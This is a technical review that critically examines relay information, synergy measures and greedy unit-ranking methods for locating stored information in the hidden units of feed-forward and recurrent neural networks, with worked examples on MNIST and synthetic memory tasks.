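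The task did not require the networks to compute XOR. If each block touches its edge of the four-cell row, a weighted sum of the cells can separate any one of the eight blocks from the rest. For example, the weights 2, 1, −2 and 0 give the small bright block on the left a score of 3 and every other block at most 2. A network could solve the task by storing the row and reading the answer directly from it.

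Recurrent networks can compute XOR, as Elman's network showed. A single tanh unit cannot compute the XOR of two binary units in one step, but a network can do it in two. One unit computes OR and another computes AND, then a third subtracts the AND result from the OR result. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies recurrent networks trained on streaming parity, a running XOR of all the bits so far, as a case in which training can produce a rule that works far beyond the training data. However, computing an XOR is different from storing a fact in encrypted form, since one unit can hold the running parity.

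Synergy is also much broader than encryption. A single tanh unit can easily compute A AND B, and most of the information in the result is synergistic by either definition above. The difficulty of XOR is a reason to expect little encryption in ordinary networks, but they could still have a lot of synergy.

Some synergy with the output is built into the design of Pakman and colleagues' networks, because the output depends on a weighted sum of hidden units and addition alone creates synergy. If an output is the sum of two independent fair bits, BROJA gives 1 bit of synergy, 0.5 bits of redundancy and no unique information. The differences between networks are more informative, because all of them had the same kind of readout.

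Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained recurrent networks with ten hidden units on pairs of decision tasks. In each task, the network had to identify which of two stimuli was stronger. When the two tasks used different input channels and the network learned them together, synergy made up a larger share of the information than when both tasks used the same channel. Training on the tasks one after the other produced less synergy, and the networks partly forgot the first task.

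Proca and colleagues interpret this as evidence that networks use synergy to integrate different sources. However, a network that handled each channel with its own unit could also show more synergy after learning both tasks. They define a pair's synergy as the information from both units together minus the information from the more informative unit alone, so two units that hold unrelated bits score 1 bit of synergy, as they do under Williams and Beer's definition. Checking the result with BROJA would help separate the two explanations.

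In separate tests on feed-forward networks, Proca and colleagues removed units in order of their synergy. Performance on an XOR task fell faster when they removed the most synergistic units first. However, a unit may score high on their measure simply because it holds information its partners lack, and removing such a unit would also hurt performance.

These results show that units in ordinary recurrent networks routinely produce synergy when they combine several inputs, contrary to the view that such networks do without it. The amount varies between networks trained on the same task. None of the studies of standard recurrent networks shows encryption in the strict sense, where a stored fact is absent from every individual unit. The examples from Bohm and colleagues all come from Markov Brains, whose gates can compute XOR in one step.

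Encryption is probably rare at the end of a trial, partly because the readout is a weighted sum, which cannot decode an XOR pair. The network must therefore have converted the answer to another form by then. This restriction does not apply during the delay, so a search for encryption should concentrate there. A suitable test would be to train networks with spare units by gradient descent and compute a fragmentation matrix for each stored fact at every step of the delay.

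## Relay information in a feed-forward network, 2023

Fragmentation analysis finds the sets of hidden units that hold a fact, but a network can hold a fact that never affects its output. Relay information adds the output to the calculation. Hintze and Adami introduced it for feed-forward networks, in which values pass from the input through the hidden layers to the output without looping back. With a single hidden layer, all the information the output receives about the input passes through the hidden units at one moment, which makes this network easier to analyse than a recurrent one.

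### Derivation

Let X_in be the correct label of an input, X_out the network's answer and Y the joint state of all hidden units. For ten equally common digits, X_in has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Before training, the answers hardly depend on the labels, so I(X_in;X_out) is close to 0. If the network makes no errors, I(X_in;X_out) is 3.32 bits.

The three-way information between label, answer and hidden layer is

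I(X_in;X_out;Y) = I(X_in;X_out) − I(X_in;X_out|Y)

The hidden layer Y determines the answer, so once Y is known, the label adds no information about the answer and the last term is 0. The three-way information therefore equals all the information the network transmits. Neuroscientists had already looked for a quantity of this type. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (2017) proposed a measure of "intersection information" between a stimulus, a neural response and an animal's choice, to separate information that neurons only carry from information that the animal also uses.

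Hintze and Adami then divide the hidden units into a set Y_R, which might relay the information, and the remaining units, Y_0. The obvious score for Y_R would be I(X_in;X_out;Y_R), but an inert unit that copies a working one would also do well on it. To remove such contributions, they condition on the remaining units:

I_R = I(X_in;X_out;Y_R|Y_0)

They also calculate this score for each digit separately. For the digit 7, X_in becomes the answer to "is this a 7?" and X_out the answer to "did the network answer 7?". If a digit appears one time in ten, the answer to the first question has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the most that an error-free network can relay about it. The ten maxima add up to 4.69 bits, more than the 3.32 bits in the label, because learning that an image shows a 7 also rules out the other nine digits. Scores for different digits therefore overlap and cannot be added.

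### What the formula measures

Expanding the formula gives

I_R = I(X_in;X_out|Y_0) − I(X_in;X_out|Y_R,Y_0)

Y_R and Y_0 together make up the whole hidden layer. If the layer fixes the answer, the second term is 0, and

I_R = I(X_in;X_out|Y_0)

Y_R no longer appears, so the relay information of a set depends only on the uncertainty that remains given the other units. In a network without errors, it is the remaining uncertainty about the label given only the units outside the set.

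Relay information reasonably predicts what knocking out the set would do. In the copy pair, the relay information of A is 0 because S can still be determined from B, and an output that can read either unit still works without A. In the XOR pair, it is 1 bit, and the network can only guess without A.

Conditioning does not solve the problem of inert copies, however. If A drives the output and B only copies A, the formula correctly gives B a score of 0, but it also gives 0 to A, which the network needs.

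Relay information can also exceed what the whole network transmits. Suppose the label is a fair bit L, and the image also contains an irrelevant fair bit N. One hidden unit holds N, the other holds L XOR N, and the output copies the second. The answers are then independent of the labels, so the full hidden layer relays 0 bits, but the second unit's relay information, conditioned on the first unit, is 1 bit. Hintze and Adami assume that a set cannot have more relay information than a larger set that contains it. This is true for an error-free network and should be nearly true for one with 96% accuracy, but it is not true in general.

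### Removing units one at a time

Twenty hidden units form 1,048,575 non-empty sets. To avoid scoring them all, Hintze and Adami use a greedy algorithm that starts with every unit in Y_R. At each step, it tries moving each remaining unit to Y_0 in turn, calculates the relay information of the units left in Y_R, and permanently makes the move that leaves the most. It stops when one unit remains. For each digit, this gives an order of removal from the least to the most important unit.

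For 20 units, the greedy algorithm needs 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 evaluations per digit. On a desktop computer, the analysis of all ten digits took about 30 seconds, compared with about 24 hours for the exhaustive search. Hintze and Adami conjecture that the greedy algorithm could analyse 1,000 units within 24 hours. At the same speed, the 500,500 evaluations per digit would take about 20 hours in total, but each evaluation would take longer because it would have to count joint states of up to 1,000 units. In addition, 60,000 images are far too few to estimate the probabilities of these states.

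A more basic difficulty is that the algorithm ranks units by how much the relay information of the remaining set falls when each is removed, rather than by their own relay information. In an error-free network with label X, moving unit a first lowers the score from H(X) to H(X|a). The drop is I(X;a), the information the unit carries alone. Moving one unit of the copy pair to Y_0 therefore lowers the score by the full bit, because that unit already reveals X, while moving the random unit of the XOR pair doesn't lower it at all. These results are the opposite of the knockout effects that the formula predicts.

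Hintze and Adami use a different score in the appendix where they justify the algorithm. They score a unit by how much its removal reduces the information that the remaining units share with the output, without conditioning on the removed units. The score for removing one unit is 0 bits in a copy pair and 1 bit in an XOR pair. For the first unit removed, the score equals the unit's relay information given all the others, so it matches the knockouts.

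The printed pseudocode differs from both. When it tests a candidate unit, it removes the unit from Y_R but conditions on Y_0 as it was before the unit joined, so the candidate is in neither set. In an error-free network, this ranks each unit by the information it adds to all the others, including those already discarded, so the ranking never changes as units leave. If two units carried the same information, both would look dispensable at every step, and the algorithm could discard one right after the other. The pseudocode also selects the unit with the minimum score. Read literally, this removes the unit whose absence leaves the least information. If one unit carried all the information and the others were constant, the algorithm would discard that unit first.

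The minimum in the pseudocode is probably a mistake, because it matches neither of two other descriptions of the method. In their later paper on recurrent networks, Hintze and colleagues describe keeping the set that retains the most relayed information, which matches the original text. Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the unit whose removal has the least effect on I_R. Hintzelab's code repository, *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, is described only as computing the decomposition "using a greedy algorithm", which is consistent with every version.

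### Importance and essentiality

Each removal lowers the relay information by ΔI, and Hintze and Adami derive two scores from these losses. A unit's essentiality is the loss caused by removing it from the full set. Its importance is the sum of all losses up to and including its own removal.

They add up the losses because in some sets every unit is needed. Removing the first unit of an XOR pair may remove all the information, so the second unit then appears to contribute nothing. A running total gives both units the full amount. But a unit's importance then also includes losses caused by other units, and the last unit in the order always receives the total for its digit, no matter how little information it carries.

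The scores also depend on whether the algorithm conditions on the removed units. Suppose the fact has two independent parts, S₁, a fair bit, and S₂, a bit that is 1 one time in ten and so has 0.47 bits of entropy. Units A and B both hold S₁, and unit C holds S₂. If the algorithm breaks ties by removing A before B, the scores are as follows:

| Score, in bits | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentiality, with conditioning | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
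| Essentiality, without conditioning | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Importance, with conditioning | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Importance, without conditioning | 0 | 1.47 | 0.47 |

B carries 1 bit but has an importance of 1.47 because its total includes the loss of C. Without conditioning, one of the identical units A and B receives the lowest importance and the other receives the highest, depending only on the tie-break.

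Hintze and Adami write that a redundant unit has zero essentiality, but the table shows that this is true only without conditioning. With conditioning, essentiality is zero for a unit that carries no information on its own, such as either half of an XOR pair. A low score can therefore indicate redundancy if it was computed without conditioning, or encryption if it was computed with conditioning.

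### Where the greedy search fails

Statisticians call the procedure backward elimination. Princeton University's *Stepwise Selection* describes it as repeatedly deleting the feature whose removal reduces performance the least, and calls it a heuristic. In a study of how to choose input features for machine learning, Kohavi and John (1997) found that greedy search did worse than best-first search, which keeps a list of alternatives and can return to an earlier one.

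Hintze and Adami offer a proof that greedy removal works if information is not stored redundantly. Suppose that, of three units, removing unit 3 loses the least information. They show that removing units 1 and 2 together can never lose less than removing unit 3 alone. This is true for unconditioned scores, since removing two units always loses at least as much information as removing one of them. But the proof compares removing two units with removing one, and finding the best single unit to keep requires comparing the removal of 1 and 2 with the removal of 3 and one other.

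Suppose the fact consists of two independent fair bits. Unit Y₁ holds the first bit and Y₂ the second. Y₃ holds both bits 90% of the time and is blank otherwise, so it carries 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. Without conditioning, removing Y₃ loses no information, because Y₁ and Y₂ still provide both bits. Removing Y₁ or Y₂ loses 0.1 bits, because the removed bit is unavailable the 10% of the time that Y₃ is blank. The greedy algorithm therefore removes Y₃ first and ends with a unit that carries 1 bit, a total loss of 1 bit. Keeping only Y₃, the best single unit, would have lost 0.2 bits.

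Y₃ repeats information in the other two units, so Hintze and Adami could count this as redundancy, which their proof excludes. But the search can also fail without redundancy. Suppose two units store a fair bit S₁ as their XOR, and a third unit holds an independent variable S₂ with 0.47 bits of information. No two units share information. Removing either unit of the pair loses 1 bit, while removing the third loses 0.47, so the search removes the third unit first. Removing one of the pair next leaves a unit that carries 0 bits, although keeping the third unit instead would have preserved 0.47.

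Hintze and Adami discuss redundant sets with the example of a network in which three units relay the information and two others jointly hold the same information. Once only these five remain, removing any one of them does not reduce the information relayed, so whether the pair or the trio survives depends on an arbitrary choice. The algorithm could follow every tied option as a separate branch, but they did not pursue this because of the computing time and because they did not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks.

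They tested the greedy search by scoring every possible set of units in the 20-unit networks. Fewer than 0.9% of the sets had at least as much information as the one the search chose. This is good evidence that the search usually finds a set near the top, but weaker evidence that it finds the right one, since up to about 9,400 sets could score as well or better. The percentage also doesn't show how many more bits the best set has than the chosen one. Sets with nearly equal scores can consist of different units, which matters if the aim is to say what each unit does.

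### Tests on handwritten digits

The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ordinary network had 784 inputs, 20 tanh hidden units and 10 outputs, and its prediction was the digit with the highest output. It reached 96% accuracy after 43 passes through the training images.

As a control, Hintze and Adami built a network in which they knew each hidden unit's function. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units and one output, to tell one digit from the other nine with 98% accuracy. They then joined the ten into one network with 20 hidden units, leaving the weights between the parts at zero and doing no further training. The output for each digit therefore depends only on its own two hidden units.

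In the composite, both importance and essentiality identified the correct pair for each digit, apart from some noise. One unit had high importance for the digit 1 but zero essentiality. Hintze and Adami point out that units built for one digit can still carry information about another, because a 1 looks somewhat like a 7.

This success doesn't follow directly from the formula. If all ten parts of the composite worked perfectly, the 18 units for the other digits would be enough to determine whether an image shows a 1, because an image that shows none of the other digits must show a 1. The pair built to detect the 1 would then have exactly 0 relay information, because the formula counts information available anywhere in the layer, even in units that have no weights to the output for the digit 1. In the actual composite, errors in the small networks and the rounding of hidden values would have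 made this process of elimination imperfect, which leaves the pair with some relay information.

This is evidence about which version of the algorithm produced the results. In a perfect composite, unconditioned essentiality would be 0 for every unit, for the same reason. Conditioned essentiality would be the information the unit carries alone, which is high for a unit built to detect the digit. The high scores in the composite therefore fit the conditioned version better, but the explanations in the text, where zero essentiality means redundancy, fit the unconditioned version. The evidence is not decisive, because errors in the small networks could also have raised the unconditioned scores. Hintze and Adami also define essentiality a second way, as the loss when a unit is removed from the minimal set instead of the full one, and by that definition a pair could score high under either version.

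The ordinary network had no such structure. It spread information about each digit over many units, and many units with high importance had low essentiality. Hintze and Adami conclude that many units hold redundant information and that backpropagation smears functions across the layer. The spread is plausible and agrees with their earlier work on smearing, but the redundancy is less certain. If the algorithm conditioned on removed units, the same pattern would mean that single units carry little information about a digit and that the information is available only from several units together.

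Sardar and colleagues used the importance scores to study adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a network misclassify it. They trained 100 networks of 20 hidden units at each of several rates of dropout, a training method that randomly disables part of the network. They put the importance scores in a table by digit and unit, and calculated smearing from it as in the 2018 work on block catching. Dropout made networks more resistant to attack within a certain range of rates, and it increased smearing over a wide range. Yet networks with less smearing resisted attacks better. They therefore recommend reducing smearing, even though dropout tends to increase it.

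The smearing scores are calculated from the running totals, so they share the same distortion. A unit that is removed late for two digits receives a high importance for both, even if it carries little information about either, and this overlap counts as smearing. The comparison between networks of equal size may still be valid if the distortion is similar in all of them. Sardar and colleagues caution that smearing scores for layers of different sizes may not be comparable.

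### Relay information and knockouts

Hintze and Adami also tested whether sets of hidden units with more relay information are more important for digit recognition. They knocked out sets of units and measured the effect on the recognition of each digit. Larger sets tend to have more relay information and to do more damage when removed, so a correlation between the two could simply reflect set size. They therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts the knockout effect from both set size and relay information.

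They report that relay information explains at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect for the composite network and at least 45% for the ordinary one, and that it has a significantly stronger influence than set size. They attribute the lower figure for the ordinary network to its information being more widely spread.

The regression result is the strongest evidence for the measure, and it fits the analysis of the formula. Relay information is the uncertainty that remains given the surviving units, so it should track the damage to the extent that the output can use the information in those units. The result supports the formula more than the greedy algorithm, because the regression does not test the order in which the algorithm removes units.

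The 75% and 45% may somewhat overstate how much variance relay information explains. If they come from the joint regression, they include the share due to set size. The two coefficients are also hard to compare unless both variables have the same scale, because set size runs from 1 to 20 while relay information about a digit cannot go much above 0.47 bits. The F statistic, above 150,000, adds little because its calculation assumes independent observations, and the sets are overlapping selections from the same 20 units. In the ordinary network, up to 55% of the variance remains unexplained, so two sets with equal relay information can have considerably different effects when disabled.

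### Two levels per unit

To count states, Hintze and Adami reduced each hidden unit's values to two levels with k-means clustering rather than a median split. Here, k-means looks for two centres that minimise the squared distances between the values and their nearest centre, then assigns each value to the closer one, so the boundary lies halfway between the centres.

The change matters most for units that respond to a single digit. Suppose a unit is close to 0.9 for every 7, which is a tenth of the images, and close to −0.9 for everything else. K-means puts the boundary near 0, and the unit scores the full 0.47 bits for the digit 7. A median split would cut through the large group near −0.9, leaving all the 7s and four times as many other images in the upper level, and the score would fall to 0.11 bits.

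Like the median split, however, k-means can magnify trivial variation and merge levels that differ in meaning.

Rounding also affects the derivation, because the two-level states may not determine the output even though the exact values do. If they don't, I(X_in;X_out|Y) is above 0, and the hidden layer appears to relay less information than the network transmits. Comparing I(X_in;X_out;Y) for the full layer with I(X_in;X_out) would show how much information the rounding loses.

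### Testing the sampling argument

Hintze and Adami argue that sampling was adequate because the hidden layer's measured entropy was 3.319 bits, which corresponds to about ten states. As further evidence, they report that the best number of clusters for the unrounded hidden states was 10 or close to it, and that the states grouped by digit when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

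The hidden layer's entropy is surprisingly low. The labels of the training images have an entropy of about 3.32 bits, so if the layer separates the digits, almost none of its entropy can come from differences between images of the same digit. Nearly every image of a 7 would have to produce the same pattern in all 20 units, however it was written. The misclassified images, about 4% of them all, would have to produce almost exactly the pattern of some other digit.

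The unrounded states can form ten clusters even if the rounded states take many more than ten patterns. Suppose each digit has a typical pattern, and each unit departs from it independently for only 2% of the images. The states would still form ten clear clusters, but the departures would add 20 × 0.14 = 2.8 bits of entropy, for a total of about 6.1. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) found that in trained networks, including one with 100 hidden units that classified MNIST digits, almost every example had its own pattern of active and inactive units. A layer of 20 units should produce fewer patterns than one of 100, but ten would be remarkably few. An entropy calculated from the network's ten possible answers, or from ten clusters, would also be about 3.32 bits, so counting the distinct patterns would help confirm the figure.

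If the figure is right, it conflicts with the expectation that redundancy is rare. At most nine units are needed to tell ten patterns apart, because each new unit can be chosen to split at least one group of patterns that the previous units left together, and ten patterns allow only nine such splits. At least 11 of the 20 units would then add nothing to the rest. Hintze and Adami expect their algorithm to fail more often when units are redundant in this way.

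The conclusion about sampling is stronger than the argument for it. If departures occur in 2% of cases, roughly 2,000 patterns would appear among the 60,000 images, and the formula puts the bias at about 0.03 bits at most. That is small compared with the 0.47 bits available for each digit, but not compared with the small losses that determine which unit the algorithm removes first.

If instead almost every image had its own pattern, the estimates would be unreliable, and the usual check would not reveal it. The full layer would still appear to determine both the label and the answer, as the derivation requires. But a large Y_0 would also appear to determine them, because each of its patterns occurs only once, so the relay information of every small set would be close to 0. Running the analysis on half of the images would expose the problem, because the scores of small sets would fall noticeably.

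## Finding relay units in recurrent networks, 2025

In 2023, Hintze and Adami left open whether relay information would also work in recurrent networks. The formula is valid only if everything the output receives about the input passes through the hidden units under study, as it does in a feed-forward network with one hidden layer. A recurrent network receives new input at every step, so its hidden state at any step may hold only part of the information the answer will depend on. Hintze and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which the informative inputs stop some time before the answer is due, and measuring relay information in between.

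### When a time step works as a channel

After the last informative input, the network receives only zeros. Each new hidden state depends only on the one before it, and the answer depends only on the final hidden state. Any information about the inputs that reaches the answer must therefore be present in the hidden state at every step of the delay. During the delay, the network works like a feed-forward network with one layer of 12 units per time step and the same weights between successive layers. An analyst can therefore apply the relay formula to each layer separately.

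Hintze and colleagues show where this argument fails with a network that keeps a running sum of inputs, each −1, 0 or 1. If the total so far and the new input are each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, the new total has an entropy of 2.20 bits but shares only 0.61 bits with the new input. The rest comes from earlier inputs, so treating the step as a channel from current input to output misses most of what the hidden units do. If the network only has to report at the end whether the total was positive or negative, the final hidden state contains all the information needed for the answer, and the method applies again.

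Measuring too early can also miss units that the network needs. A single view of a moving block shows its position but not its direction, so the network must store the first position until the second view arrives. If the starting position is independent of the direction, the hidden state after the first view shares 0 bits of information with the direction. Every set of units, including those that store the position, then has a relay information of 0 about direction.

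The condition can be relaxed for single concepts. In one version of the memory task, three independent bits arrive at steps 4, 7 and 10. Later inputs cannot supply the first bit again, so it must be in the hidden state from step 4 onwards, and its relay information is meaningful from then on. Hintze and colleagues state that they measure only after all the information is in, but they also present maps for all 15 steps of this version, which is justified because the bits are independent.

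### The two states of an LSTM

The state of a simple recurrent network or a GRU is its 12 hidden values, but an LSTM's state also includes 12 cell values. In the LSTM equations in PyTorch's documentation, all three gates and the new content depend on the previous hidden values, so the hidden values affect the next step separately from the cell values.

Analyzing only the cell values can therefore miss stored information. For example, suppose a unit's cell value stays at 2, and its output gate opens if the unit's previous hidden value was high and closes if it was low. The hidden value would then remain near 0.96 or near 0, depending on where it started, so it would hold one bit throughout the delay that the cell value does not.

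Hintze and colleagues present 12 columns for all three designs and refer to information in the "hidden or cell states", but do not specify which they recorded for the LSTM. Recording only one omits half of the state, except at the moment of the answer, when the output layer reads only the hidden values. This omission can inflate relay information scores, because relay information is meant to exclude whatever the remaining units also hold but cannot exclude a copy in unrecorded values. A complete analysis would treat each unit's hidden and cell values as a pair, or rank all 24 values.

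### Tasks and training

In the memory task, the network monitors three sensors and later reports whether each reading was above or below the mean. The block task is harder because the network has to combine several sensors and time steps to answer questions about size, direction and brightness. Both tasks are synthetic, although the paper's abstract also mentions real-world data.

One to five steps of zeros separate the last informative input from the answer. Hintze and colleagues trained separate networks for each of the five delays, and a sixth group with a delay drawn at random from the same range for each sequence. They included the random delays because simple recurrent networks can be very sensitive to timing. A network trained to answer at the eleventh step may fail if the answer is due one step later.

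Each network had 12 recurrent units and three outputs, one per concept. Hintze and colleagues trained each network by gradient descent until its accuracy reached 98%. If it had not done so after 2,000 passes through the data, they started again with a new one. They collected 20 successful networks for each combination of design, task and delay regime, or 720 in total.

The paper analyzes only networks that learned their task, so a gap in a map cannot simply mean that the network never learned the concept. But the paper does not report how many networks failed. If simple recurrent networks failed more often at long delays, the ones that succeeded might store information in unusual ways.

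If a network reports a fair bit with a 2% error rate in each direction, its answer carries only 0.86 bits of information about that bit. This is the total available to the hidden units, so a score somewhat below 1 bit does not mean the method has missed some of the stored information.

### From a ranking to a matrix

Hintze and colleagues apply the 2023 greedy algorithm to each concept separately. This produces a matrix of 12 units by three concepts. As in the feed-forward work, each entry is a running total of the information lost.

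With 12 units, the greedy search needs 78 evaluations per concept, compared with 4,095 for an exhaustive search. Hintze and colleagues rely on the 2023 tests as evidence that the greedy order is close to the best one. They could have checked this directly, because at the speed of the 2023 exhaustive search, scoring every set for all three concepts at one time step would take less than two minutes per network. The check would have been useful because recurrent networks may contain more redundant units, a known cause of failure.

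### Knockouts by concept

The paper's introduction describes a test that adds noise to the units identified by the method and, as a control, to randomly selected units. The results instead come from setting units to zero. Hintze and colleagues point out that adding noise to unbounded LSTM cells is a problem and that networks can tolerate noise in single units. They do not explain what happened to the random control, and the knockout plots do not include one.

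For each concept, they knocked out all 12 units, then progressively smaller sets of the units ranked highest for that concept. After each knockout, they measured accuracy on all three concepts. Knocking out the units ranked highest for one concept reduced accuracy on that concept more than on the other two. Knocking out large sets reduced accuracy on all three. The pattern appeared in both tasks and all three designs.

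The other two concepts serve as a control. The knockout removes the same number of units in the same way for all three, so neither the number of units removed nor general damage to the network explains why the target concept is impaired most. This is good evidence that the ranking distinguishes between concepts.

It doesn't show how much better the ranking is than chance, because the accuracy expected from a random knockout depends on how the network stores the concept. The table gives average accuracy on one binary concept after knocking out four of 12 units. The network is assumed to have always been right before the knockout and to guess when the information is gone. The last column also assumes that the top four units include every unit that holds the concept.

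| Storage of the concept | Four random units | Four top-ranked units |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 83% | 50% |
| Two copies, either one sufficient | 95% | 50% |
| Two units, both required | 71% | 50% |

If a ranked knockout reduced accuracy to 70%, it would be a clear success in the second case but no better than a random knockout in the third. A random baseline for each network would show which case applies.

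A second useful comparison would rank the units by plain mutual information with each concept. If that ranking predicted the damage equally well, conditioning on the remaining units would add nothing in practice. The 2023 study used a regression to separate the effect of relay information from that of set size. The recurrent study reports average accuracy curves with confidence intervals, but no comparable figure for how much of the damage relay information explains.

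Hintze and colleagues also write that knocking out units not identified with a specific concept has no significant effect. But the plotted knockouts all remove top-ranked units. They show that units ranked highly for one concept matter less for the others, not that low-ranked units are unimportant. Removing the lowest-ranked units first and recording when accuracy begins to fall would test the claim directly.

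The knockouts also cover only part of the experiment. For the memory task, the caption specifies networks trained with random delays, and the block plots follow the same layout. If those networks had random delays too, the plots cover 120 of the 720 networks. The other 600 learned a fixed delay. Information tends to move between units in simple recurrent networks trained that way, so the method has been validated least where it would be most useful.

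In the LSTMs, the effect of a knockout depends on which values the experimenter sets to zero. For example, a cell value might be 2 or −2 depending on the stored bit. If only the hidden value is zeroed, the cell can restore its correct sign at the next step. The hidden value can likewise write the bit back to the cell if only the cell value is zeroed. The concern about unbounded cells implies that Hintze and colleagues intervened on the cell state, but they do not specify whether they also zeroed the hidden values.

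### Units per concept and concepts per unit

To measure smearing, Hintze and colleagues used k-means clustering to divide the 36 scores in each network's matrix into a high group and a low group. They changed high scores to ones and low scores to zeros, and treated a one as meaning that the unit relays the concept. They counted how many units relay each concept and how many concepts each unit relays. In both tasks and all three designs, concepts were spread over several units, and some units relayed more than one concept.

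The networks had ample room for such spreading, since three two-level units could hold the three bits and leave the other nine free for copies or mixtures. The training did not reward using fewer units. The result shows that training does not lead to compact storage by default, which agrees with what Tomoda and colleagues found when they trained networks without their separation penalty.

The counts are less informative because k-means sets a different boundary for each network. For example, the best division puts scores of 0.4 in the high group if a matrix has 30 scores of 0, five of 0.4 and one of 1, but in the low group if it has 24 scores of 0, six of 0.4 and six of 1. A score of 0.4 bits would therefore count as relaying a concept in one network but not in the other. K-means also always finds two groups, even if the scores hardly differ.

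The counts also depend on whether the algorithm conditions on the units it has removed. If four units hold identical copies of a concept, the count is four with conditioning and one without. If two units store a concept jointly as an XOR, the count is one with conditioning and two without. So the finding that concepts spread over several units could reflect redundant copies or joint storage, depending on which version of the algorithm produced it.

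The number of concepts per unit has a similar problem. A two-level unit can share at most 1 bit in total with three independent concepts, but a unit that came last in the rankings for two of them would appear to hold almost 2 bits. A unit with four levels, like the one that encodes brightness and size, could actually hold that much. Publishing each unit's plain mutual information and number of levels beside the running totals would let readers tell which explanation is right.

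### Cluster plots with fewer units

Many studies of recurrent networks treat the hidden state as a point in space and ignore single units. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these points vary most, and researchers usually plot the first two. Hintze and colleagues did this for one simple recurrent network trained on the memory task. Its 12-dimensional hidden states formed eight clusters, one for each combination of the three bits. The plot shows that the network keeps the combinations apart, but it doesn't show which units do so.

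They then removed units from the analysis, starting with those ranked lowest for a given bit, and repeated the PCA on the remaining units' values. The network itself was unchanged. As they removed units, the points for the two values of that bit separated more clearly. Removing units in random order, averaged over 50 orders, separated the points less well. This is the only random control in the results, and it comes from a single network.

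Three standard scores measured the separation. The caption correctly describes a high silhouette score as good, but wrongly describes a high Davies-Bouldin score and a low Calinski-Harabasz score as good. The silhouette score compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and higher is better. The Davies-Bouldin index divides the spread within clusters by the distance between them, so lower is better. The Calinski-Harabasz index divides separation by spread, so higher is better. *The Silhouette coefficient and the Davies-Bouldin index are more informative* (Chicco, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores this way, and the documentation for *davies_bouldin_score* in the Python library scikit-learn also gives lower values as better.

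The caption may simply swap the names of the two curves. Switching them back would make both descriptions correct and leave the conclusion intact. Chicco and colleagues use the reciprocal of the Davies-Bouldin index, for which higher is better, but this would explain only one of the two reversals. If the names are right and Hintze and colleagues mistook which direction is better on each curve, two of the three scores count against their conclusion. The silhouette score is unaffected, so it is the safest of the three to rely on.

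Better separation also does not show that the removed units were irrelevant, which is how the paper describes them. For example, a network might have two units, one that is at 0.9 or −0.9 depending on bit A and another that does the same for bit B. With both units in the plot, the silhouette score for A is about 0.59, because B spreads each cluster out. Removing the second unit raises the score to 1. But A was perfectly readable before, and the network still needs the second unit to report B.

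The algorithm also nearly guarantees this improvement, because it selects units whose values differ with A, and a plot of those units will usually separate the two values of A. A unit that copies A would improve the plot just as much whether or not it affects the output. The comparison with random orders confirms that the ranking finds units that carry A, but only the knockouts test whether the network uses them.

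### Limits and later work

Hintze and colleagues tested only two tasks, which they kept simple to make the method easy to follow. They did not vary training settings such as the learning rate, because they believe no single setting would completely counteract smearing. They also did not use dropout, which tends to increase smearing in feed-forward networks, although nobody had examined its effect in recurrent ones. They foresee no significant limitation except possibly in extremely large networks.

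Large networks are difficult to analyse because the analysis must be repeated at every time step to follow stored information, and the number of possible joint states doubles with each added two-level unit. The method also requires an interval after all the informative input has arrived and before the network produces its answer. Many recurrent networks have no such interval, including speech recognisers that output words while still receiving audio. The method suits networks that classify a complete sequence or read a whole phrase before translating it.

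No independent group appears to have replicated the study. The closest later work on selecting units is *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026), which chooses a subset of units without labels by minimising "mapping entropy", a measure of how much the subset blurs the distinctions between states of the full layer. Networks reduced to these units lost much less predictive performance than networks reduced to the same number of random units. The 2025 knockouts did not include this comparison. The result supports the general idea of selecting units by information, but it does not test relay information in recurrent networks, because the experiments pruned a single hidden layer and the paper leaves other architectures to future work.

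*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* identifies critical units in recurrent networks by intervening during limited windows of time. It tests the method on two synthetic tasks with known correct answers. In one of them, which uses a ring network, it recovers the circuits that hold a pattern of activity still or move it around the ring.

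No one has tested relay information this way in a recurrent network, although the test would be easy to build. An experimenter could train three four-unit networks, one for each bit of the memory task, and combine them into one network with zero weights between the groups, as Hintze and Adami did with their ten digit networks. Because the three bits are independent, the other eight units could not reveal a bit by elimination, as they could with digits. A correct method would therefore assign each bit only to units in the group trained on it.

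## Whether information stays in the same units, 2019 to 2026

A relay map describes a single time step. Because a recurrent network recomputes its hidden state at every step, information may move to different units before the network has to answer. Hintze and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis at successive steps. They found that information mostly stays in the same units in GRUs and LSTMs but moves between units in simple recurrent networks. They interpreted this movement as a sign that simple networks have difficulty preserving information.

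### Maps of a 15-step run

For one network of each design, Hintze and colleagues mapped how much information each of the 12 units relays about each concept at each step. The maps are clearest for the version of the memory task in which concepts A, B and C arrive at steps 4, 7 and 10 of a 15-step run. In the GRU and the LSTM, information about a new concept shifts between units for about three steps and then stays in place, whereas in the simple recurrent network it keeps moving.

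Concept C arrives at step 10 and settles around step 13, which leaves about two steps to observe whether it stays in the same units. Concept A is a better test because about eight steps remain after it settles, and B and C arrive during those steps.

Whether information moved also depended on training. Simple networks trained with a random delay of one to five steps kept information in the same units, much as GRUs and LSTMs did, while those trained on one fixed delay moved it between units. Hintze and colleagues describe the movement as characteristic of the simple architecture, but this comparison shows that simple networks can also store information in fixed units with suitable training.

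### How much the maps change

Hintze and colleagues compared the designs on two scores, using 20 networks per condition. One is the correlation between the maps at different time steps, and the other is the overlap between the units that carry the same information at different steps. Both scores were lower in simple networks than in GRUs and LSTMs. The researchers also tested each network's accuracy at delays of 0 to 9 steps, most of which were not used in its training. They plotted the results without stating values, but the scales of the plots give the approximate range of the averages.

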